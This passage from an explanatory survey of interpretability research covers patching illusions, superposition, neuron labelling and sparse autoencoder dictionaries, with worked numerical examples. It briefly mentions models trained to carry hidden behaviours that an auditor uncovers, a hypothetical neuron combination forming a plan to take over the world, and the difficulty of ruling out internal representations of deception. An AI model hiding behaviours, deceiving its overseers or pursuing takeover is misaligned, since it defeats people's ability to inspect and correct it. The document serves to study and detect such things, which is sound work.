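We now patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), using x = 3 as the base and x = 7 as the source. The base activation is (3, 0, 3), and its part along this direction is (1.5, 1.5, 0). For the source activation, (7, 0, 7), that part is (3.5, 3.5, 0). Replacing the base's part with the source's turns the base activation into (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 4 + 3 = 7. The patch reproduces the source's output by activating the second neuron, although the third neuron still holds 3.

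Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). One way to detect it is to remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Here that leaves (0, 1, 0), and patching along it does nothing, because the second neuron is 0 for both inputs.

In a reply, Wu, Geiger and others argued that some reasonable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. A network can spread a variable over several neurons, some of which have no effect on the output by themselves, so the check may reject a direction that correctly locates the variable. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to our three-neuron example, where the direction leaves out the only neuron that matters.

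### Several explanations of one network

Even when a patch uses the network's normal route, more than one explanation can pass the test. For example, a network can decide whether exactly one of two inputs is true, with 1 for true and 0 for false, using two neurons. The first neuron adds the inputs, and the second is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. The output is the first neuron minus twice the second.

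One explanation is that the network counts the true inputs and subtracts 2 if both are true. Another is that it computes whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then subtracts the second result from the first. We can get the "at least one" variable by subtracting the second neuron's value from the first's, although no single neuron represents it.

The two explanations pass every possible swap. Suppose only one input is true in the base and both are true in the source, and we copy the "both" variable. The first explanation keeps the count at 1 and predicts 1 − 2 = −1. The second keeps "at least one" at 1 and predicts 1 − 1 = 0. Each prediction is correct for its own swap because the explanations hold different variables fixed, which requires different changes to the neurons. The first swap changes only the second neuron, while the second raises each neuron by 1.

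Méloux and colleagues point out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that many algorithms can align with the same network. A perfect alignment score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one.

### Unrestricted alignment maps

In the example above, both explanations at least describe the network's arithmetic. The problem becomes much worse if we allow any reversible function, instead of just a rotation, to match activations to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it.

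The proof assumes, among other things, that the input can still be determined from each layer's activation and that some activation in each layer can produce any required output. A complicated enough function can recover the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variable. After a swap, it can supply an activation that makes the network produce the required output. The function therefore carries out the algorithm, while the network only has to preserve the input and produce an output.

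Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model has to predict "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. With non-linear maps, agreement reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps reached near-perfect agreement only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

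Restricting the maps to linear ones makes the test informative again, but it would miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complicated a map should be, a problem researchers also faced with probes.

Testing an alignment in new settings helps. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the required map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs. Wu and colleagues had already tried their linear method on a randomly initialised model of Alpaca's size. The best alignment reached 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to 0% in tests with new prices, contexts and answer formats. A non-linear map might do better on these tests, so passing them is strong evidence only if the map is also simple.

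### Matching claims to tests

In response to these failures, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to claim less from each experiment. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates three kinds of question. The first is whether two things occur together, as when a probe predicts refusal. The second is whether changing one thing changes another on average, which patching and steering can answer. The third is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

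In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. For example, a paper might call a set of heads "the circuit" for a behaviour after showing only that patching those heads changes the behaviour. The count depends on how the annotators interpreted words like "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

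Joshi and colleagues place claims that a component was necessary for a particular answer on the third level, and say that such claims are very difficult to verify. This seems too pessimistic for changes to individual activations. We can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else specified exactly, which is impossible in medicine or economics. It is harder to determine what would have happened if the model had "believed" something else, because we first have to know which activations correspond to that belief.

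When more than one explanation fits the evidence, one recommendation is to state which explanations the evidence can't tell apart and claim only what they have in common. How much this non-uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. To steer a model, we may only need to find a group of directions that together contain a concept, but to edit one fact we need to separate it from neighbouring facts.

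Neel Nanda and colleagues have proposed a more practical standard, judging interpretability methods by their performance on useful test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task predicts success elsewhere only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail later. A monitoring tool can be useful without meeting this condition, but a method for reading a model's rules has to meet it.

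### Interventions on Chinchilla

Most of these experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt with a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They examined how it picks the letter A, B, C or D in a multiple-choice question once it has identified the right answer. Smaller models in the same family couldn't do this. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, while the largest scored 68%.

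Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. Lieberum and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter's score. When they patched the outputs of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly switched to the letter that was correct for the first question.

Some of these heads, which the researchers called correct letter heads, appear to work as follows:

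1. Earlier heads carry information from the text of the correct answer to the final token.
2. At the final token, a correct letter head forms a query that stands for something like "the third item in the list".
3. The query matches the key at the third label, so the head attends to "C".
4. The head copies "C" into the residual stream and raises its score.

Lieberum and colleagues compressed these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The heads therefore seem to represent both a position in a list and something specific to the usual letters. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

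The researchers also couldn't fully explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, though they suspected that later layers weaken scores that are too high. The study didn't cover how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct, which is most of what makes the questions hard. The work took a lot of manual effort, some of which researchers have since automated with methods such as attribution graphs.

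Outside researchers couldn't repeat the study because DeepMind had not released Chinchilla's weights. Open-weight models remove that obstacle, but the largest are too big for most university computers. Storing 405 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 810 gigabytes of memory before the model processes any text.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large open models on shared machines for researchers to experiment on. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to save or replace, and the service applies it while the model runs and sends back the results. The service has offered models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. That model has 16,128 attention heads, so patching each one separately at a single token position still takes 16,128 runs for every pair of prompts.

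## Whether single neurons are readable parts

If each of GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons had one recognisable role, researchers could label each one and read the labels much as they read the terms of a regression. They also wouldn't have to choose a property to look for in advance, as they do with probes, because the weights already specify every neuron.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Early work on image models gave some support to the idea that single neurons are readable parts. InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, has neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. *Curve Detectors* argued that these neurons have no meaningful second function, or at most a very rare one.

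Other neurons in the same network were harder to label. One responded strongly to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if several apparently unrelated things activate it, and monosemantic if only one does. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation of this neuron, that it doesn't detect something cats and cars have in common. If that is right, the label has to be "cat or car", and we can't tell from this neuron alone which is in the picture.

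A second piece of evidence comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which describes a car detector in InceptionV1 whose output seemed to spread into several neurons of the next layer that mainly detected dogs. The network appeared to be storing "car" in neurons it also used to detect something else.

### Five concepts in two neurons

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Elhage and colleagues developed this explanation in 2022 using very small networks. They proposed that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons uses a different combination of neurons for each concept, and that these combinations overlap.

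Suppose a network has to represent five concepts with two neurons. It can place them at equal angles around a circle, 72° apart. To keep the example simple, we let the neurons take negative values:

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Rain | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Piano | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Bread | 0.31 | −0.95 |

All five concepts change neuron A, so it is polysemantic. To detect a concept, the network multiplies the two activations by that concept's row and adds the products. If only a cat is present, the total for "cat" is 1, but "car" and "bread" each get 0.31 because their directions overlap with the cat's. "Rain" and "piano" each get −0.81. Researchers call these unwanted totals interference. The network can remove them by subtracting 0.31 from every total and setting negative results to zero, which leaves 0.69 for "cat" and 0 for the others.

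This can fail when two concepts occur together. A cat and a car are read correctly, since both totals are 1.31 and the others are negative. But a cat in the rain gives activations of 0.19 and 0.59, so "cat" and "rain" each get a total of 0.19 while "car" gets 0.62. After the subtraction, only "car" is left. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same kind of error, in which "dog" and "heart" together produce "apple".

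The confusion between overlapping concepts is tolerable when the concepts are sparse, meaning that each one is rare. If each of five concepts appears independently on 1% of inputs, two or more appear together on only 0.1% of inputs. A network that reserved one neuron for each of two concepts would avoid the confusion but couldn't represent the other three, at least one of which would appear on about 3% of inputs. If each concept appeared on half of all inputs, two or more would appear together on 81% of inputs, and the overlapping arrangement would be nearly useless.

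If language models do this on a large scale, labels for individual neurons can't be a good list of a model's parts, because the real parts are directions that span multiple neurons. Many researchers accepted this and began training sparse autoencoders to find those directions.

However, a neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines someone who has never heard of entropy studying a device that measures it. The reading rises when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the observer concludes that the device measures two unrelated things.

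### Automated labels

Nobody can label millions of neurons by hand. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 do it for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 307,200 neurons. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees passages that activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
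2. GPT-4 then gets only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some text.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and gives the explanation a score.

GPT-4's explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. A low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no simple function, since GPT-4 may have written a poor explanation or predicted the neuron's activations poorly from a good one.

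A short explanation also works poorly if a neuron responds to two different things. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides a neuron's activity into groups and finds a separate explanation for each. The method scores each explanation by how well it predicts activations on new data. For the InceptionV1 neuron, a method like this might return two labels, "cat faces" and "car fronts".

### Cammarata's essay

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and the GPT-2 XL study, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

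Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He also re-examined the car detector that seemed to spread into dog neurons, and found that no later neuron recovers "car" from that combination. He knows of no other published example of a detector that seems to spread this way.

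Cammarata's alternative explanation is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then extends to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find two strings that seem unrelated. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, quotes another of his examples, a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" in them too.

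Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 are better evidence than these examples, because they test a prediction of the superposition hypothesis. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should have more arbitrary mixtures. He trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, with existing architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and found the network broadly readable at every size. Small versions had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and large versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

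With network size and training data held fixed, the improvements also raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Some of the earlier difficulty in interpreting neurons therefore came from a network that had learned badly. These results come from image classifiers, though, and a language model has to cover far more subjects.

### Neurons with one main job

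In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. GPT-3's neurons have almost no negative activations, but in many newer models each neuron computes two weighted sums, applies the Swish function to the first, and multiplies the result by the second. If the sums are 3 and −2, Swish turns the 3 into 2.86 and the activation is −5.7. When the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream instead of adding it, so its two poles can have different roles.

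Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons, because a neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each. Even if we count every neuron whose two poles each have one main job, 90% of poles would correspond to 81% of neurons, assuming the poles are independent.

The percentage also depends on how much weak activity the audit includes. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. When he looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He says the figures are meant to give only a rough idea of a network's state.

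He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and leaves the details to a companion paper.

Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, compared with the 1.7% that he and his colleagues could interpret in 2023. The sample's margin of error is only about 4 percentage points, so chance can't account for the difference. But the 2023 figure measures something else, the share of neurons whose activations GPT-4 could largely predict from a short explanation.

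A neuron can easily pass the second test and fail the first. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on every mention of the Titanic, which is one token in a thousand, and is spread evenly between 0 and 2 on all other tokens. The label "Titanic" is right about every strong activation but accounts for only about 20% of the variance, because weak activations are so much more common. *I Can See Everything* likewise warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison. That comparison also switches from GPT-2 XL to a newer and much larger model.

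### Tests on more models

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The audit used a different model, so these results are not a direct check of the 90% figure.

They first tested whether weak activations matter. On each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's average prediction penalty by 2.9%. For example, a penalty of 2 would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%. This partly justifies focusing on strong activations when labelling neurons.

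They then traced what activates each neuron and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- Another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison.
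- The researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that any such replacement could repair.
- The agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that a short description can cover a neuron's important activations, and accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

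The sparsity result depends partly on which neurons the researchers count. They left alone the shared expert, which runs on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. inneratom-ai also applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
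|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These results come from a blog post and need independent confirmation. If they hold, better labels alone won't make the explanation of a single prediction short enough for a person to follow. Someone tracing a prediction in the largest Gemma model would have 286,000 labels to consider for every token.

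Some neurons are easier to understand from what they add to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

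They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. This is consistent with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, in which Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons can represent a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

The labels have practical uses too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

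### The criterion for one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Nanda thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

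*The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that they might all be made in Italy. With enough ingenuity, we could find something in common between almost any five things, so a unifying label is worth little until it correctly predicts new cases. The Italian label implies that the neuron should respond to Italian coffee machines but not to German sports cars. The V-shape label has passed some tests of this kind, since pool tables activate the neuron it describes and snail shells don't.

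The essay quotes Cammarata as saying that monosemanticity is "almost the wrong question", because he now thinks of neurons as controlling which information passes through a region of the network. That may be a better way to study them, but it makes a count of neurons with "one main job" harder to interpret, because almost anything could count as a job.

### Combinations of neurons

Nanda also objects that even if every neuron's label were correct, the labels could miss what neurons do in combination. Hindustan Times reports his deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

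GPT-3's 4,718,592 neurons form about 1.1 × 10^13 pairs and 1.8 × 10^19 groups of three. Checking the pairs alone, at one per second, would take roughly 350,000 years. Most combinations presumably do nothing of interest, but the labels for single neurons don't show which ones to check.

In an essay, Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each solved word helps with the ones that cross it. As researchers label more of the network, "every explanation is tightly constrained by everything around it". He therefore suggests it may be easier to understand a whole network than only the parts we care about.

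Suppose the two neurons in Nanda's pair, "pointed" and "sock", each add 1 to the total of a later neuron, which has a constant of −1.5. The total is positive only if both are active, so the later neuron detects the combination. It has its own label, which has to fit the other two. If researchers had labeled it "French verbs", they could infer from the mismatch that at least one label was wrong. If every important combination had a neuron like this, 4.7 million labels could cover all the pairs that matter.

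But a combination can also affect the network when no single neuron represents it. If the "sock" neuron contributes to an attention head's query and the "pointed" neuron contributes to a key, their effects multiply, and the pair changes where the head attends. Even if the labels of both neurons were correct and consistent with all their neighbours, researchers would still have to examine the head's weights to learn what the two do together.

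## Sparse dictionaries of features

Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to decompose a truth probe. With an SAE, researchers can search for directions that span many neurons without choosing the concepts in advance. A complete dictionary of these directions would cover everything the model represents, and if researchers labeled each entry, they would have something close to a list of the model's concepts.

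### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activations saved from one place in a model, such as the residual stream at the middle layer. It processes an activation x in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies x by a separate list of weights for each feature in the dictionary and adds a constant. This gives one total per feature.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the totals to zero. The remaining totals are the feature activations, fᵢ(x).
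3. The decoder multiplies each feature activation by that feature's direction, dᵢ, and adds the results to a constant vector b.

The result is an approximate copy of the activation:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "capital city" with direction (1, 0), "France" with (0, 1), and "Paris" with (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, we set the constants to zero and also use the directions as the encoder's weights.

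For the activation (3, 4), the totals are 3, 4 and 5. The top-k sparsity rule keeps only the k largest totals. If k is 1, only "Paris" remains, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), an exact copy. For the activation (3.5, 3.5), the largest total is 4.9, again for "Paris", and the copy is (2.94, 3.92). The squared error is 0.56² + 0.42² = 0.49, or 2% of the activation's squared length of 24.5.

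Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make a penalty, called the loss, as small as possible. With top-k, the loss is just the squared error. The older L1 method uses ReLU in place of top-k and adds a charge for the total amount of feature activation. If every direction has length 1, the loss is

loss = (squared error) + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

where λ sets the strength of the charge. At λ = 1, describing (3, 4) as 5 × "Paris" costs 5, while describing it as 3 × "capital city" plus 4 × "France" costs 7, so training favours the description with one feature. The charge also has an unwanted effect called shrinkage. Lowering the activation of "Paris" to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the error but saves 0.5 on the charge, so the SAE learns activations that are too low. A newer variant, JumpReLU, avoids this by giving each feature its own threshold and charging for the number of active features instead of their size.

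An SAE's equation resembles a regression with no interactions, since it is a plain sum, and only a few of its terms are active at a time. But the house equation calculates a price from a home's area and age, whereas the SAE's equation splits up an activation that the model has already computed. It doesn't contain the rules that earlier layers used to get "Paris" from the text, or those that later layers use to turn "Paris" into an answer.

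### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Early SAEs were trained on very small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token on average, and their reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

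Some features were quite abstract. One was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function to do the adding. When the researchers gave Claude a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and held this feature at five times its maximum activation, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. The feature clearly affects how Claude reads code, although its activation would never be that strong without intervention.

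Features can also correspond to intermediate steps. Claude completes "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". The five features whose removal most weakened this answer represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Templeton and colleagues describe this example as somewhat cherry-picked. The California feature was the 97th most active on the prompt, so someone who looked at just the most active features would have missed it.

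A month later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported a 16-million-feature dictionary for one layer of GPT-4. The researchers used top-k and reduced the share of dead features to 7%. To measure what the dictionary missed, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's copies. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this damage with that caused by setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero ruins the model, so even a bad copy gets a high score.

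Both dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but according to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Larger dictionaries contained rarer concepts, and the trend suggested that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features. For a model as wide as GPT-3, that dictionary would have about 25 trillion weights, 140 times as many as GPT-3, and would cover only one layer.

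A concept may not need its own feature, since features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Still, Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list of features. They expected that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude. They had no estimate of how many features there are and didn't know how to tell when they had found them all.

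### Dictionaries for newer models

Most of the dictionaries researchers have released since then are for much smaller models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The "millions" in the title is the total number of features across many separate dictionaries. The smallest model alone accounts for 5.5 million, because it has 28 layers, with three dictionaries per layer and about 65,000 features in each. A concept that stays in the residual stream for ten layers could add ten features to this total. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the dictionaries cover only the residual stream in the first nine layers.

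Larger dictionaries didn't always work better. For attention outputs, He and colleagues found that reconstructions from the 65,000-feature dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably than those from the 16,000-feature ones.

Barez and colleagues list Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 as the main open collections for models with more than 10 billion parameters. These collections cover Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, the largest of which have 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth of Kimi K3's total. At least one model with more than 400 billion parameters also has an open dictionary. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), Goodfire released SAEs for only one layer of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

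The largest models will also need bigger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that, within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed more features to reach the same error with the same number of them active.

### Whether the features can be counted

In the example above, the SAE described (3, 4) as 5 × "Paris". If we remove "Paris" from the dictionary and let two features be active, the description becomes 3 × "capital city" plus 4 × "France". Both descriptions are exact, so the activation doesn't determine whether the model has a feature for Paris. The answer depends on the size of the dictionary and the sparsity rule.

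The same thing happens in real dictionaries, where researchers call it feature splitting. The 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude had one "San Francisco" feature, which split into two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also add concepts that the smaller ones lack, such as a group of earthquake features, and no size is clearly the right one to stop at.

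A feature can also be inactive when its label applies. In our three-feature dictionary, the "France" feature is active for the activation (0, 4), which might stand for Lyon. It is inactive for Paris because the "Paris" direction already includes most of the "France" direction. This is called feature absorption. Barez and colleagues describe a real case in which a feature for words that start with S was not active on "short" because a separate feature for "short" was active instead. So an inactive "deception" feature doesn't show that the model isn't representing deception. Researchers can detect absorption by comparing a feature with a linear probe for the same concept, but only for concepts they have thought to test.

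Even SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, often share fewer than half of their features if they start from different random weights, according to Barez and colleagues. Features for common, clear concepts tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. Groups of related features may be more stable than individual ones.

Dhor and Chen (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Structure* that better training won't fix this, because the loss concerns only a single layer. An SAE can minimise it with features that have no particular relation to what the next layer does. They propose also requiring that the next layer turn each feature into a combination of features in the dictionary. When this holds, a table of numbers describes how the features change from one layer to the next. The table's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain patterns, don't depend on which of many equivalent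 dictionaries we choose.

Dhor and Chen prove that researchers can estimate these eigenvalues from data, with an error that halves when the sample size quadruples. Their measurements on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched this rate, while those on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B fell short of it. However, the eigenvalues are not a list of concepts. On a task where the model has to choose the right name, their associated patterns predicted the effects of ablations better than random directions did, but worse than principal components, a much older statistical method. Dhor and Chen conclude that researchers cannot interpret the part of a model they can reliably identify.

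Another approach is to change the model. Mathematicians have shown that a dictionary can be unique, apart from details such as the order of its entries, if its directions are close enough to perpendicular. Ordinary language models are unlikely to meet this condition. Barez and colleagues describe recent work in which Miller and colleagues train the language model and the SAE together and force the directions apart. This makes the features easier to recover, but they are the features of the retrained model, which may represent things differently from the original.

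### The unexplained remainder

A larger dictionary may not remove all of the error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of many SAEs trained on GPT-4. One part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the other depends only on how many features can be active at once. For a dictionary with 16 million features and 128 active at a time, the first part is about 5% of the variance and the second is 18%, according to the formula. If the formula holds for larger dictionaries, adding features would remove less than a quarter of the remaining error.

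Gao and colleagues suggest the rest could be random noise or some other kind of structure. Random noise would be less of a concern, because the model might not use it. But Wes Gurnee's *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024) found that replacing GPT-2 small's activations with an SAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions at least twice as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. The missing part therefore includes information the model uses.

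### Random networks and ordinary neurons

If an SAE's features come from what a model has learned, they should be much worse for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the original models and copies with random weights. A language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature.

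In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. A control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared scored close to chance, so the test can detect activations with no pattern in them.

SAEs can get high description scores on random networks, probably because these networks still preserve information about which token they received. A feature that is active only on "the" is easy to describe, whether or not the model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas features in the trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. SAEs do seem to pick up some learned structure, but a high description score isn't evidence of it.

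Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, made a comparison that needs no dictionary at all. They treated each neuron in an MLP layer as a ready-made feature, with its incoming weights as the "key" and its output vector as the "value". These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | SAE | All neurons | Ten most active neurons |
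|---|---|---|---|
| Score of automated descriptions | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Variance captured | 70% | 100% | 16% |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Features a person couldn't interpret, out of 50 | 35 | 36 | 32 |

The neurons did almost as well as the SAE and showed practically no absorption. Using only the ten most active neurons on each token brought the description scores almost up to the SAE's, but those ten capture too little of the layer's output to replace the SAE.

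These results support Cammarata's view that neurons are a reasonable place to look for features, but not his estimate that nearly all of them are clear. The human judge couldn't interpret about 70% of either kind. But the judge was one person who looked at ten texts per feature, so many of the failures may come from the short inspection.

Templeton and colleagues had found a larger difference in Claude, where a random sample of neurons was clearly less interpretable than a sample of features. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream, which combines the output of many layers, while Ye and colleagues compared neurons with an SAE for the same MLP layer.

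### Comparisons with probes

A dictionary might still be useful if its features helped with practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets, focusing on difficult conditions, such as very few examples or wrong labels, where meaningful features should help most. Probes that used SAE features sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve the results.

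Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of request, including jailbreaks. Linear probes on the original activations did better than probes on SAE features, and the team then made SAE research a lower priority.

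Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests are unfair because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Kenny Peng and colleagues make this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). Barez and colleagues similarly recommend probes for a chosen concept and SAEs for finding out what concepts there are.

Templeton and colleagues also compared their features with simple directions calculated from the same few examples they had used to find the features. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most of them failed to steer Claude as expected. They note that this is weak evidence about probes trained on more examples.

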